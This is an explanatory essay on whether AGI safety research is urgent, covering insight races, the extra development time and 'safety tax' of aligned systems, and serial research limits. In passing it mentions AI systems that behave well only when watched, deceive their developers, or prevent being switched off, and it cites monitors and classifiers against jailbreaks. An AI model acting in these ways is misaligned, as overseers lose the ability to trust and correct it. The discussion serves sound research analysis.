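# Is AGI safety research urgent? How the order of safety and capability discoveries changes the answer

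## What it means for safety research to be time-sensitive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single program that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and teach itself enough chemistry to run its laboratory would count. People who expect such systems have argued since at least 2008 about when safety research must happen. Some think it must be far advanced before anyone can build AGI. Others think it can happen while AGI is being built, or will go better later, when there is more to study.

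Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, for example by finding a training method that lets a model write longer programs without errors. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, above all by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learns from a numerical score. If the score counts only the dirt removed, the robot has no reason to steer around a baby on the floor, a priceless vase or a frayed electric wire. Safety research includes finding a way to convey goals that also covers the cases nobody thought to list. The two kinds of research overlap, since a robot that does what its owner wants is also more useful.

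Both kinds of research depend on insights, meaning discoveries that a design needs and that more money or computing power alone does not supply. One example is gradient descent, which trains a neural network by nudging each of its internal numbers in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Money lets a company run more steps of gradient descent, but it would not have given the company the idea. *Views on when AGI comes*, another forum post, lists gradient descent, search and probability distributions among the significant ideas behind AI, and says that many such ideas can't be discovered until earlier ones have been.

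Research is time-sensitive when it loses much of its value if people do the same work later. We can measure the value of a year of a researcher's work by how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a year on some problem lowers that probability by 4 in 100,000 if the researcher does it now, and by 1 in 100,000 if the researcher does it five years from now. The work is four times as valuable now, so it is strongly time-sensitive. If the two values were about equal, the work could wait with little loss, and if the later value were higher, the work should wait.

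The ratio is separate from importance. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that for every line of an AGI's source code, somebody should ask what happens if it has a bug or if a cosmic ray flips a bit. That work may be vital, but nobody can do it before the source code exists, so its value today is zero.

### Why later work may be worth less

The most obvious reason safety research is time-sensitive is that it has a deadline. A method for giving AGI the right goals comes too late if someone has already deployed an AGI that pursues the wrong goals and that nobody can switch off. If this were the only reason, V would stay level until the deadline and then drop to zero. Nobody knows the date, so the more likely AGI is to arrive before a project ends, the lower the project's expected value. A project due to finish in 2035 loses a third of its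 expected value if there is a one-in-three chance that AGI comes first.

Work can also lose its value well before the deadline, because some steps cannot be hurried. Suppose a safety method takes six steps, each of which lasts a year and needs the result of the one before. A team that starts five years before AGI will not finish in time, however many people it hires. The latest start date is therefore the deadline minus the length of the whole sequence. Byrnes suspects that much safety work is like this, including conceptual research, persuading a field of something counterintuitive, and building and debugging large software tools.

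Safety research is also time-sensitive because early choices limit what anyone can do later. A safety finding may arrive years before AGI and still be of little use because developers have already committed to a design that it shows is unsafe. Byrnes imagines researchers discovering late that they need to abandon the whole approach and start again. Once one path to AGI is widely known and nearly complete, another could hardly catch up. Delaying AGI would help with the deadline and the slow steps, but it would do little to solve this problem if developers spent the extra years building on the same design.

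But later researchers will know more, which is a reason to wait. The Singularity Institute, the non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), conceded this in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). It expected that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer, and concluded that people should work first on things whose benefits compound, such as theories of how a program could rewrite itself and keep its goals, or better forecasting methods. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more critical in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011). He thought there was a good chance that new tools for thinking about intelligence would make the Institute's work moot before AGI existed. If so, the ratio for that work was below one, and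 donors should have kept their money for later.

### The racing-to-insight scenario and the parallel scenario

How steeply the value of safety work falls depends on how one pictures the research as a whole. In the racing-to-insight scenario, safety and capability research each need a certain number of insights, and the outcome depends on which gets them all first. If safety needs S insights and researchers find s a year, while capability needs C and they find c a year, safety research finishes first when S/s is smaller than C/c. For example, if safety needs 20 insights at one a year and capability needs 30 at two a year, AGI arrives after 15 years, but researchers learn how to make it safe only after 20.

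*What are the relative speeds of AI capabilities* (2020), a question on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions that would help safety research finish before capability research. The safety field could have more or better researchers, need fewer or easier insights, or borrow more from capability research than it lends.

The clearest early version of this picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), he supposed that the future depends on a race between "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals that stay stable as it improves itself, and AI without such goals. He thought Friendly AI was the more mathematical problem and required a long series of dependent steps, while builders of unfriendly AI could combine many separate pieces and make more use of raw computing power. He inferred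 that slower economic growth was probably good news, because it would push back the deadline for solving Friendly AI.

One reader objected that a slowdown which affects both kinds of research equally only postpones the result. This is correct, because halving both s and c doesn't change which kind finishes first. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if growth speeds up capability research more than safety research. He gave reasons to expect this, but no measurements.

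In the parallel scenario, safety findings arrive alongside the systems they apply to, one capability level at a time. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who had once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, described this scenario in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). Developers would first build early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers. Researchers would study these systems' thinking and ethical behaviour and work towards a theory of both. Humanity would then decide, knowing far more, whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe in advance, partly because nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a mathematically precise goal. A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* similarly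 objected that safety and capability "must co-evolve", and added that even a primitive prototype helps a great deal in thinking about safety.

In the racing-to-insight scenario, a researcher should start now. If the steps depend on one another, an idle year delays the completion of the safety stock by a year, and adding staff later cannot make up the lost time. The researcher should preferably work on the insights that others are waiting for, and should be wary of publishing anything that adds to the capability stock. In the parallel scenario, the same researcher can work on faults that existing systems show and leave other faults until a system shows them, because years of theory in advance may concern a machine that nobody ever builds. There is still some urgency, because findings about one generation of systems have to arrive before developers move on to the next.

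Goertzel's plan also depends on early systems showing warning signs that people can act on. He thought a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly improves itself far beyond human intelligence, was possible but very unlikely before some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. Even if progress is gradual, though, noticing a fault doesn't guarantee that people can fix it. Byrnes notes that researchers studying a deceptive early AGI might have no idea how to stop the deception, or might apply a patch that only makes it harder to detect.

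A comment on the forum post *Does the following seem like a reasonable brief summary* describes a range of possibilities. At one end, developers build the default kind of AGI and fix problems as they find them. At the other, safe and unsafe AGI lie at the end of separate research paths that need "dozens of non-overlapping insights". The commenter put a lot of weight on the possibility that the paths have already separated. If they have, choosing among current lines of AI research is already a safety decision.

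### How the question arose

Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the Institute turned to safety, which it then called the Friendly AI problem.

The dispute about order was public by 2008. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay by Yudkowsky about his change of mind. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it "will take longer than building the first powerful AGI". He concluded that a group that insisted on doing safety first was unlikely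 to be the first to build AGI, and that its work was unlikely to affect the future.

Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was the AGI problem itself, with many of the possible solutions ruled out as unstable, rather than a separate module. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, saw no point in reaching AGI faster without knowing that the plan would lead to a good outcome. Nobody in this exchange claimed that safety work would be quick. They disagreed about whether its slowness was a reason to go ahead with building AGI, as Legg thought, or to hold back, as his opponents did.

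People still disagree about how far MIRI meant to build Friendly AI itself. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, criticises what he describes as MIRI's plan of around 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI. He argues that a small team could never have become confident enough that it had found every hidden problem, even if the technical task had been easy. A commenter who had been in regular contact with MIRI's researchers for about a decade remembered a different plan, which combined technical progress with building a public research field and improving the judgement of key decision-makers.

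MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes theoretical work from 2013 and a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017, which MIRI's leaders judged in 2020 to have "largely failed". By 2023 MIRI thought that alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Most of its researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. It therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

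One MIRI staff member dissented from the decision in the update, arguing that research remained the organisation's greater advantage in the medium to long term. A reader replied that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that Newton, Darwin and Einstein had each changed a field suddenly. The small number of attempts is a fair reason to doubt that the problem is hopeless. The three scientists are weaker evidence, because they all succeeded and none worked to a deadline.

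MIRI turned to policy because it judged that the remaining steps in safety research would take longer than the time left, so a year of effort would achieve more by postponing the deadline than by completing one more step before it. That is closer to a judgment that safety research is urgent than to a judgment that it is not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), by contrast, considers the interests of particular people and finds that, for many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

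### The assumptions that decide the answer

People who disagree this much about urgency usually disagree about an earlier step in the argument. The first question is how many more discoveries a safe design needs than an unsafe one. If it needs none, a safe design is possible as soon as an unsafe one is. If it needs more, urgency depends partly on how well the work can be divided, because a large field could make up for lost years on tasks that divide well. It also depends on whether researchers can make those discoveries without capable models to study. If they can't, starting early gains little, and delaying capability research also delays safety research.

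Even work that people can do today may be more or less valuable in five years, depending on what they learn in the meantime and what developers have committed to by then. AI systems that do research could make any of these estimates wrong, by doing decades of work in months or by speeding up capability more than safety. This leaves the claim that safety must stay ahead of capability at every stage, and the question of how much a month of delay is worth when waiting also has downsides.

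## When a safe design takes longer than an unsafe one

A safe AGI could take longer to build than an unsafe one for two reasons. Its builders may need insights that the builders of an unsafe AGI don't need. And even if both groups know the same things, the group building the safe AGI has more to build and test. Missing insights make safety research urgent because somebody has to find them before the unsafe design is ready. Extra building time means that the group building the safe AGI also needs a head start, a faster method or competitors who agree to wait.

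### Counting the missing insights

In the earlier example of the racing-to-insight scenario, each kind of research found insights at a fixed rate, so the winner was certain from the start. Real discoveries come irregularly. Suppose instead that safety research needs k more insights, capability research needs m more, and each new insight is independently a safety insight with probability p. While neither side has finished, researchers have found at most k − 1 safety insights and m − 1 capability insights, so one side must finish by the time they have found k + m − 1 in total. Safety research therefore finishes first if at least k of the next k + m − 1 insights are safety insights.

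Gamblers face the same problem when they divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Pascal and Fermat solved it around 1654. They saw that the fair division depends on how many rounds each player still needs to win, not on how many each has won. Similarly, a safety field with a long record of success is no better off than a new one if both still need ten insights.

If each side needs five insights and p is 1/2, safety research has a 50% chance of finishing first. If safety needs ten and capability still needs five, at least ten of the next 14 insights must be safety insights for safety to finish first. Of the 16,384 equally likely sequences of 14 insights, 1,471 meet that condition, so doubling the number of insights safety needs cuts its chance from 50% to 9%. If the safety field then doubles its rate of discovery, so that it finds two insights for every capability insight, p rises to 2/3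 and its chance rises to 48%. Doubling the rate therefore helps almost as much as halving the number of insights needed.

If nobody does safety research until capability researchers have made two of their five discoveries, safety researchers have to find ten insights before capability researchers make their last three. The safety researchers' chance of finishing first falls from 9% to 2%. The table shows the effect of the same delay for lists of different lengths, with p = 1/2.

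| Safety insights needed | Chance if work starts now | Chance after a late start | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 88% | 9 |
| 2 | 89% | 69% | 20 |
| 5 | 50% | 23% | 27 |
| 10 | 9% | 2% | 7 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.1 |

Delaying safety research does the most harm when the race between safety and capability research is close. Researchers who need one insight will probably find it in time even after a late start, while those who need 20 will almost certainly be too late even if they start early. Beyond a certain point, greater difficulty therefore makes an early start less valuable, though people sometimes cite the difficulty of the problem as a reason for urgency. Slowing capability research then does more good, which is roughly what MIRI concluded in 2023.

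The model assumes that insights arrive independently. In practice, one discovery can lead to several others, and this clustering makes the result less predictable, which helps the side that is behind. Some safety insights may also have to come in a fixed order. If so, hiring more people does not raise p by much.

The model also assumes that researchers know the list of insights they need. Capability researchers can tell they have finished because the machine works, but safety researchers get no such signal, which is why Wei Dai objected to MIRI's old plan. Someone who doesn't know the length of the list can average over the rows of the table. If safety is equally likely to need two insights or ten, the chance of success is about 49% with an immediate start and 35% with a late one. Most of the difference comes from the case where safety needs only two insights, so someone who hopes the problem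 is easy still has a good reason to start immediately.

Some of the conditions in the 2020 LessWrong question raise p (more or better researchers, easier insights), and others lower k (a shorter list of insights, borrowing from capability research). If capability researchers will find five of the ten safety insights in time anyway, the safety field has to find only the other five, and its chance returns to 50%. One reader who answered the question thought this might happen with robustness (good behaviour in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Capability researchers have their own reasons to want both.

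The same reader suggested a way for safety to win that the coin-tossing model leaves out. A safety method might work so well, and so early, that capability researchers adopt it and nobody finishes the unsafe design. The reader's example was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train a model to imitate a person assisted by copies of the previous model, and then to repeat the process with the new model. To win this way, a method has to appeal to people who do not care much about safety. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competitiveness in performance, cost and date. Kokotajlo thought that value learning, which trains advanced AI systems to have human values, would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost, but would probably take longer to get working than other proposals. It would therefore help only if developers waited for it.

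In the model, safety research is not urgent if a safe design needs no further insights, or if capability research will supply them all in time. It is only slightly urgent if the safety field has one insight left to find. If the field has two left, starting late already does significant harm.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that a lack of insights is the main obstacle to AI safety. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that no single "magic" insight will solve the problem and that AI safety, like computer security, will need several imperfect layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure. One of his examples is MD5, an algorithm that computes a digital fingerprint of a file. Researchers knew about its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks emerged in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. A field could win the race in the table and still have no safe product,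 because somebody has to build the insights into working systems.

### Extra building time

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) set aside missing insights and compared two projects with access to the same capability discoveries and similar computing power. One is a responsible project that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people and whose goals nobody has matched to human ones. He proposed that the responsible project normally needs at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the calendar time that a chain of dependent steps takes, however many people work on it.

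If the reckless project takes two years, the responsible one takes at least three. If the reckless project takes more than four years, the claim is only that the responsible one takes at least two years longer, so at least 12 years when the reckless one takes ten. This claim is fairly modest, especially since it allows the responsible project an almost three in four chance of failure. But even a one-year gap is enough for the reckless project to finish first if it is less than a year behind.

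Yudkowsky argued first from other kinds of engineering, which he called the outside view. He listed six demands that normally add at least 50% to development time: safety of any kind, working the first time in conditions that nobody can test in advance, withstanding strong forces, never failing catastrophically, holding up when optimisation pushes the system into unusual behaviour, and matching complicated details of what the user wants. He thought developers would need unusual luck to meet two or more of these demands without taking 50% longer.

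Yudkowsky's examples include space probes, which engineers check extremely carefully because nobody can correct them after launch. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had to keep their code smaller than that of larger Linux projects. Yudkowsky guessed that approving each element added far more than 50% to the time. He also thought that, even without regulation, a nuclear power plant that usually does not melt down is harder to build than a coal plant.

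Yudkowsky's inside view starts from how an AGI project would work. Engineers who don't fully understand a system can't tell which part will nearly fail, so a responsible project has to over-engineer everything. Nobody knew in advance that the O-rings, the rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters, would behave unexpectedly, so nobody could have strengthened only those. Yudkowsky expected the responsible project's programmers to build tools for monitoring the AGI, including a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. They would have to avoid large opaque neural networks in the parts they need to understand. They couldn't rent Amazon's servers, because they wouldn't trust Amazon with the code or want the AGI in close contact with the internet. People would have to approve the AGI's major actions, which limits how fast it can work. When something odd happened, the programmers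 would stop and find the cause, while a reckless project would try patches until the system seemed to run again.

In July 2017, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote a longer list of possible setbacks, which he later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company that could have a self-improving AGI within a year if it ignored the consequences, and asked what might force it to stop and redesign. For example, its programmers might want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about a forbidden subject, but find that its thoughts are scattered across many components and that collecting them in one place requires a redesign. They might forbid it to think about deceiving people, then find that it can no longer ask them useful questions. Or they might discover that the system is easy to trick or blackmail, and need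 many months to harden it.

Three faults that each took four months to fix would use up a one-year lead. Soares also compared an AGI with a space probe because he believed that most catastrophic software faults in the space industry come from a normally reliable module that produces a wrong but plausible output at a bad moment. He expected early AGI to consist of many modules that depend on one another in this way. We can't use the list to estimate how many such faults a real project would meet, because he made it up in one sitting and warned against reading it as a representative sample. He thought the real difficulty would come earlier, when the developers might see that the system intended to kill everyone and have no idea how to change it.

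### How well the analogies hold

The only definite number in Yudkowsky's outside view is NASA's hundredfold cost. That need not mean even a twofold delay, because a company with enough money can have many engineers check different parts of the code at once. For the other examples he gives no durations, only his judgement that the extra time is probably above 50%. Some of the pairs also differ in more than safety. A reactor is harder to build than a coal plant partly because it is a different kind of machine. Comparing a reactor that has containment and emergency cooling with one that has neither would be more informative.

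The space probe is the most important analogy because it depends on having only one attempt. Developers routinely correct today's AI models after release. AGI resembles a probe only if its first serious failure also prevents people from fixing it, for instance because the system can stop them from switching it off. Goertzel assumes in his gradual plan that most failures will be milder. So the analogy shows that engineering is slow when the first attempt has to work, but it can't show that AGI is such a case.

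People on either side could cite aviation, which took decades to become safe but carried passengers throughout. Barak notes that about one in 16 million modern commercial flights has a fatal accident, but that the rate of deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Airlines could keep flying while engineers learned from the crashes because society could survive each accident. Barak does not think AI can follow the same course. He expects progress comparable to going from bicycles to spaceships within a decade, and a general-purpose system can go wrong in far more ways than an aeroplane.

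Yudkowsky also relied on the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. He recalled an experiment in which students' "average case" forecasts for their work were indistinguishable from their "best case" forecasts, while the results were usually slightly worse than their "worst case". This is a good reason to distrust any schedule for a safe AGI, but the reckless project will run late too. If both take twice as long as planned, the ratio of their durations stays the same, so optimism matters to his proposition only if people underestimate safety work by a larger factor than the rest of the work.

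A stronger objection is that even a reckless project would have to do part of the alignment work, because a company wants a product that follows instructions. Barak even counts safety and alignment as AI capabilities, which become more valuable as people use AI for more important things. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people preferred a small version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to an ordinary GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. A sensible competitor would not have skipped that training to save time. The time gap between a careful company and a realistic rival is therefore smaller than the one in Yudkowsky's proposition.

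However, customers reward only the safety they can see. A model that behaves well when watched but otherwise pursues other goals would sell as well as a safe one. Some precautions also make a product worse. OpenAI launched the image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and Leike notes that those two spread more widely, though they also differed in other ways. A careful project differs from a commercial one in doing the safety work that customers dislike or do not notice, and a company under pressure will be most tempted to skip that work.

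### What developers pay today

The safety tax is the extra time, extra money or lost performance that comes with choosing a safe system over an unsafe one. In LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, the two extremes are a zero tax, which leaves nobody a reason to deploy the unsafe system, and a maximum tax, where making the system safe leaves it useless. Leike divides the tax into lost performance, development costs and delay before release. He guessed that developing InstructGPT cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a usable assistant, but by late 2022 it could do the same in three because it reused data and code. Leike warned that this saving would not last, because future models would do work that people struggle to evaluate, and training them would need methods that did not yet exist.

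Most later estimates measure lost performance. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with 32 billion parameters that had already been trained in step-by-step reasoning. That training had raised its average score on three mathematics and science tests from 41% to 63%, but had also raised the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully from 17% to 60%. Further training on 1,000 harmful questions with short refusals reduced the harmful share to below 1%, but the test score fell to 32%, lower than before the reasoning training. Using a different set of 1,000 examples, in which the model reasons at length before it refuses, lowered the test score by only 7 points but left the harmful share at 31%.

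The safety training took about 10 minutes in the first case and 15 in the second, on eight processors. It added negligible time but severely reduced performance, so a single figure for the safety tax can mislead.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of the loss. Each training step makes a small change to the numbers inside a model. They calculated which change would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflicted, they subtracted the part of the safety change that worked against reasoning. A model with seven billion parameters went from 44% to 93% on their safety tests, while its average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. A model twice that size reached 94% on safety and improved slightly on the other tests. When they applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, it lost about 1.3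 points on a broad test of knowledge.

The improvement still made the model less helpful. False refusals rose from 4.67% to 22.33% on a set of harmless requests, many of which resembled harmful ones. Without extra training against false refusals, the rate would have reached 47.67%. The method replaced much of the loss in reasoning with a loss in helpfulness, although rival methods of similar strength refused more.

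Developers also pay for safeguards that run alongside a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two smaller models that screen what users ask Anthropic's Claude and what it answers. The researchers estimated the overhead by pricing the tokens, or pieces of text, that each classifier would read and write at Anthropic's public rates. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. Anthropic estimated an overhead of about 1% for the next generation. OpenAI monitors its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and describes the computing cost as significant. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that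 reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power.

Some methods may have only small drawbacks from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic texts to the material a model learns from at the beginning of its training. This improved the model's later alignment with only a marginal effect on general capability, and needed no new algorithm. Surveys differ on whether some loss of capability always remains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best remedies left a slight loss, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found no basis for assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The results of Sun and colleagues favour the second view if we look only at reasoning, and the first if we also count refusals.

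Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of why the tax is sometimes small. The theory assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the direction for safety is at right angles to the direction for some capability, a developer can change one without affecting the other. If the angle is smaller, changing one also affects the other. Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as the square of the cosine of the angle. At 60 degrees the rate is one quarter, and developers can still get 87% (the square root of three quarters) of the largest possible safety gain without changing the capability. Because the cosine is squared, the rate does not show whether the two directions help or hinder each other. Young separately proves that the tax can be negative, so that improving a capability also improves safety.

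Young's result about model size is more useful for judging urgency. In Young's theory, part of the tax exists because safety and capability really overlap, as when knowledge of viruses helps both vaccine makers and terrorists. The rest comes only from the model packing unrelated concepts into too few dimensions. That part shrinks as models grow, provided the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. Researchers could plot the tax on each task against model size. They can wait for larger models to solve the problem on tasks where the tax falls, but developers have to change what they train the model to do where it levels off. Young proves these results under the stated assumptions but doesn't test them on real models.

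These figures give limited support to either side of the dispute about AGI. They mostly concern models that refuse harmful requests, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares were worried about systems that pursue goals of their own. They also provide little information about calendar time. Leike's figures of nine and three months are the most relevant to Yudkowsky's proposition, but they describe models far weaker than AGI. Still, the fall from nine months to three and the fall in classifier overhead from 23.7% to about 1% show that engineers can reduce a tax quickly once they have a working method and a reason to make it more efficient.

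### How the tax changes with capability

A tax of 1% today doesn't imply a tax of 1% for AGI. The forum post *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* claims that for almost any agent that achieves a goal safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. That is plausible, but the unsafe agent might be better by a tenth of a percent or by a factor of a thousand. A commenter on the post thought that every agent below some threshold of ability, probably not far above an average person's, is essentially safe, and that this threshold was the hardest part of the problem. If so, we could learn very little from today's models about the tax above it.

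*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes the tax as varying with capability. For each capability level, it considers the total spending on safety needed to avert the danger, as a proportion of total spending on capability. Some problems need solving only once. For example, builders can keep using the same fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings. Other problems grow with the technology, as in computer security, where each advance gives attackers new openings. Many are a mixture, requiring a major solution and then a small permanent cost.

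He expects the required tax to be low at first, because a weak technology can do little harm, and to settle at a constant level once there is nothing general left to discover about making the technology safe. In between, developers have to do the safety research as well as take precautions, so the tax usually peaks then. How hard it is to get every developer to do this depends mostly on how high the peak is, but also on how suddenly it comes and how long it lasts.

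Suppose developers have spent $100 billion on capability and $5 billion on safety, and that a tax of 5% has been enough. The next advance will cost another $20 billion in capability spending, but it requires a tax of 30%. Total safety spending must then reach 30% of $120 billion, or $36 billion, so developers need to spend another $31 billion on safety. About 60% of all new spending has to go to safety, when they are used to less than 5%. If safety work takes longer than capability work, they also have to stop and wait for it.

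Barak recommends that developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, this protects them only if the share is large enough for the peak. With a fixed share, nobody needs to know when the peak will come, but computing power is wasted in all the years when a smaller share would do.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that the safety tax will peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superhuman. He thinks early AGI will have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, because it would struggle to gather power and its developers would be watching for attempts. He expects that by the time of strong superintelligence, people and AI systems will have had a lot of practice at alignment and will probably have worked out much of the theory. In the middle stage, the systems are dangerous, the theory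 is incomplete, and AI may have automated capability research further than safety research. He says he is not very confident in this account.

A reader questioned the later decline in the tax, which depends partly on advanced systems becoming good at philosophical reasoning. Such reasoning helps to recognise what is safe when nobody can run a test. The reader saw only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what its developers wanted would be good enough at this without special effort. If that estimate is right, the tax may stay high for much longer. Soares expects severe difficulties with the very first AGI, so on his view the tax is already high at the point where Cotton-Barratt thinks it is still low.

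These disagreements about timing affect what researchers should do now. If Soares is right, researchers have to finish the necessary methods before the first AGI exists, and they should already be steering developers towards designs that people can inspect and correct. If the peak comes later, there is more time for the hardest problems, and early AGI systems may help with them. Safety work on the first AGI is still urgent in that case, because it is the first dangerous stage and, as Cotton-Barratt points out, nobody can go back and deal with it later. If safety adds a moderate, permanent overhead with no real peak, the most valuable research reduces the overhead of known methods. Companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, so this research is the least urgent for anyone else.

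Developers might also avoid paying the full safety tax on every task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such a system costs ten times as much to run and handles 1% of tasks, it adds only 9% to the total running cost. The proposal makes research on costly methods worthwhile even in a competitive market. It requires someone to recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand, so it helps less when a system causes harm during a task that looked harmless. It lowers only running costs, so it would not shorten the months of redesign that Soares describes.

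According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax and getting developers to bear it, for example by persuading them or helping them coordinate. Because of his view of the peak, Cotton-Barratt recommends more political work of the second kind, so that agreements are in place when developers need them. Such agreements can take years to negotiate, so even someone who expects the peak to come well after the first AGI has reason to start on them now.

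## Research that more people cannot speed up

Doubling the number of people doesn't halve the time some research takes, just as sending twice as many diplomats doesn't halve the time a government needs to reach an international agreement. Painting a house is a simpler example. Suppose ten rooms each need three coats of paint, each coat takes two hours per room, and every coat has to dry overnight. One painter needs about eight days. Ten painters can work in different rooms at once and finish in three days, but a hundred painters would also need three days because the coats still have to dry. Work that finishes sooner when more people share it, like painting separate rooms, is parallelisable. Applying the three coats is serial work because each coat has to wait for the one before.

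Computer scientists call the limit Amdahl's law. If a program spends a fraction p of its running time on steps that can run side by side, extra processors can make it at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. If the remaining steps take a tenth of the original running time, the program can run at most ten times as fast, even with a million processors.

### Soares's toy model

Soares imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought a more realistic case was 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also yields 900 useful years. The other 100 person-years fall into four pieces of 25 years each, which extra people cannot shorten. These four pieces can run at the same time, but the whole programme still takes at least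 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away and the long pieces of research start now, they will finish a year before AGI arrives. The work that can be done in parallel is much less urgent, since 180 people could start it 21 years from now and still finish in time.

Now suppose that a discovery brings AGI two years closer, but in exchange the safety field gets all 900 person-years of parallelisable research done. When AGI arrives in year 24, researchers have also done 24 of the 25 years in each long piece. They have completed 996 of the 1,000 person-years and still can't align the AGI. Hiring four more people would not help, because the last year of each piece has to follow the other 24.

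| | Parallelisable work (180 people) | Each long piece |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible duration | 5 years | 25 years |
| Latest start if AGI is 26 years away | 21 years from now | 1 year from now |
| Latest start if AGI is 24 years away | 19 years from now | 1 year ago |

The model also implies a minimum size for the field. Finishing 900 person-years of work in 25 years takes 36 fully productive researchers. With only 20, the parallelisable work would take 45 years, and the shortage of people would be the bottleneck. Soares's more realistic version assumes that only one researcher-year in 20 is useful, which raises the minimum to 720 researchers. A commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* argued in 2013 that semiconductor research was more likely than safety research to have reached its serial limit, because it was saturated with money and safety research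 wasn't.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so losing two years would not necessarily be fatal. It changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise have come between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI is equally likely to come at any time between 15 and 45 years from now, the field already has a 33% chance of being too late, and losing two years raises that chance to 40%. A discovery that brings AGI forward by two days raises it by about 0.02 percentage points. One reader asked Soares for such numbers because nearly everything people do shifts the date a little and other effects are often larger. Whether parallelisable safety research is worth bringing AGI forward depends on whether others would have finished the same work in time anyway. If they would, the research does not justify bringing AGI forward by even two days.

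### When a favourable ratio is not enough

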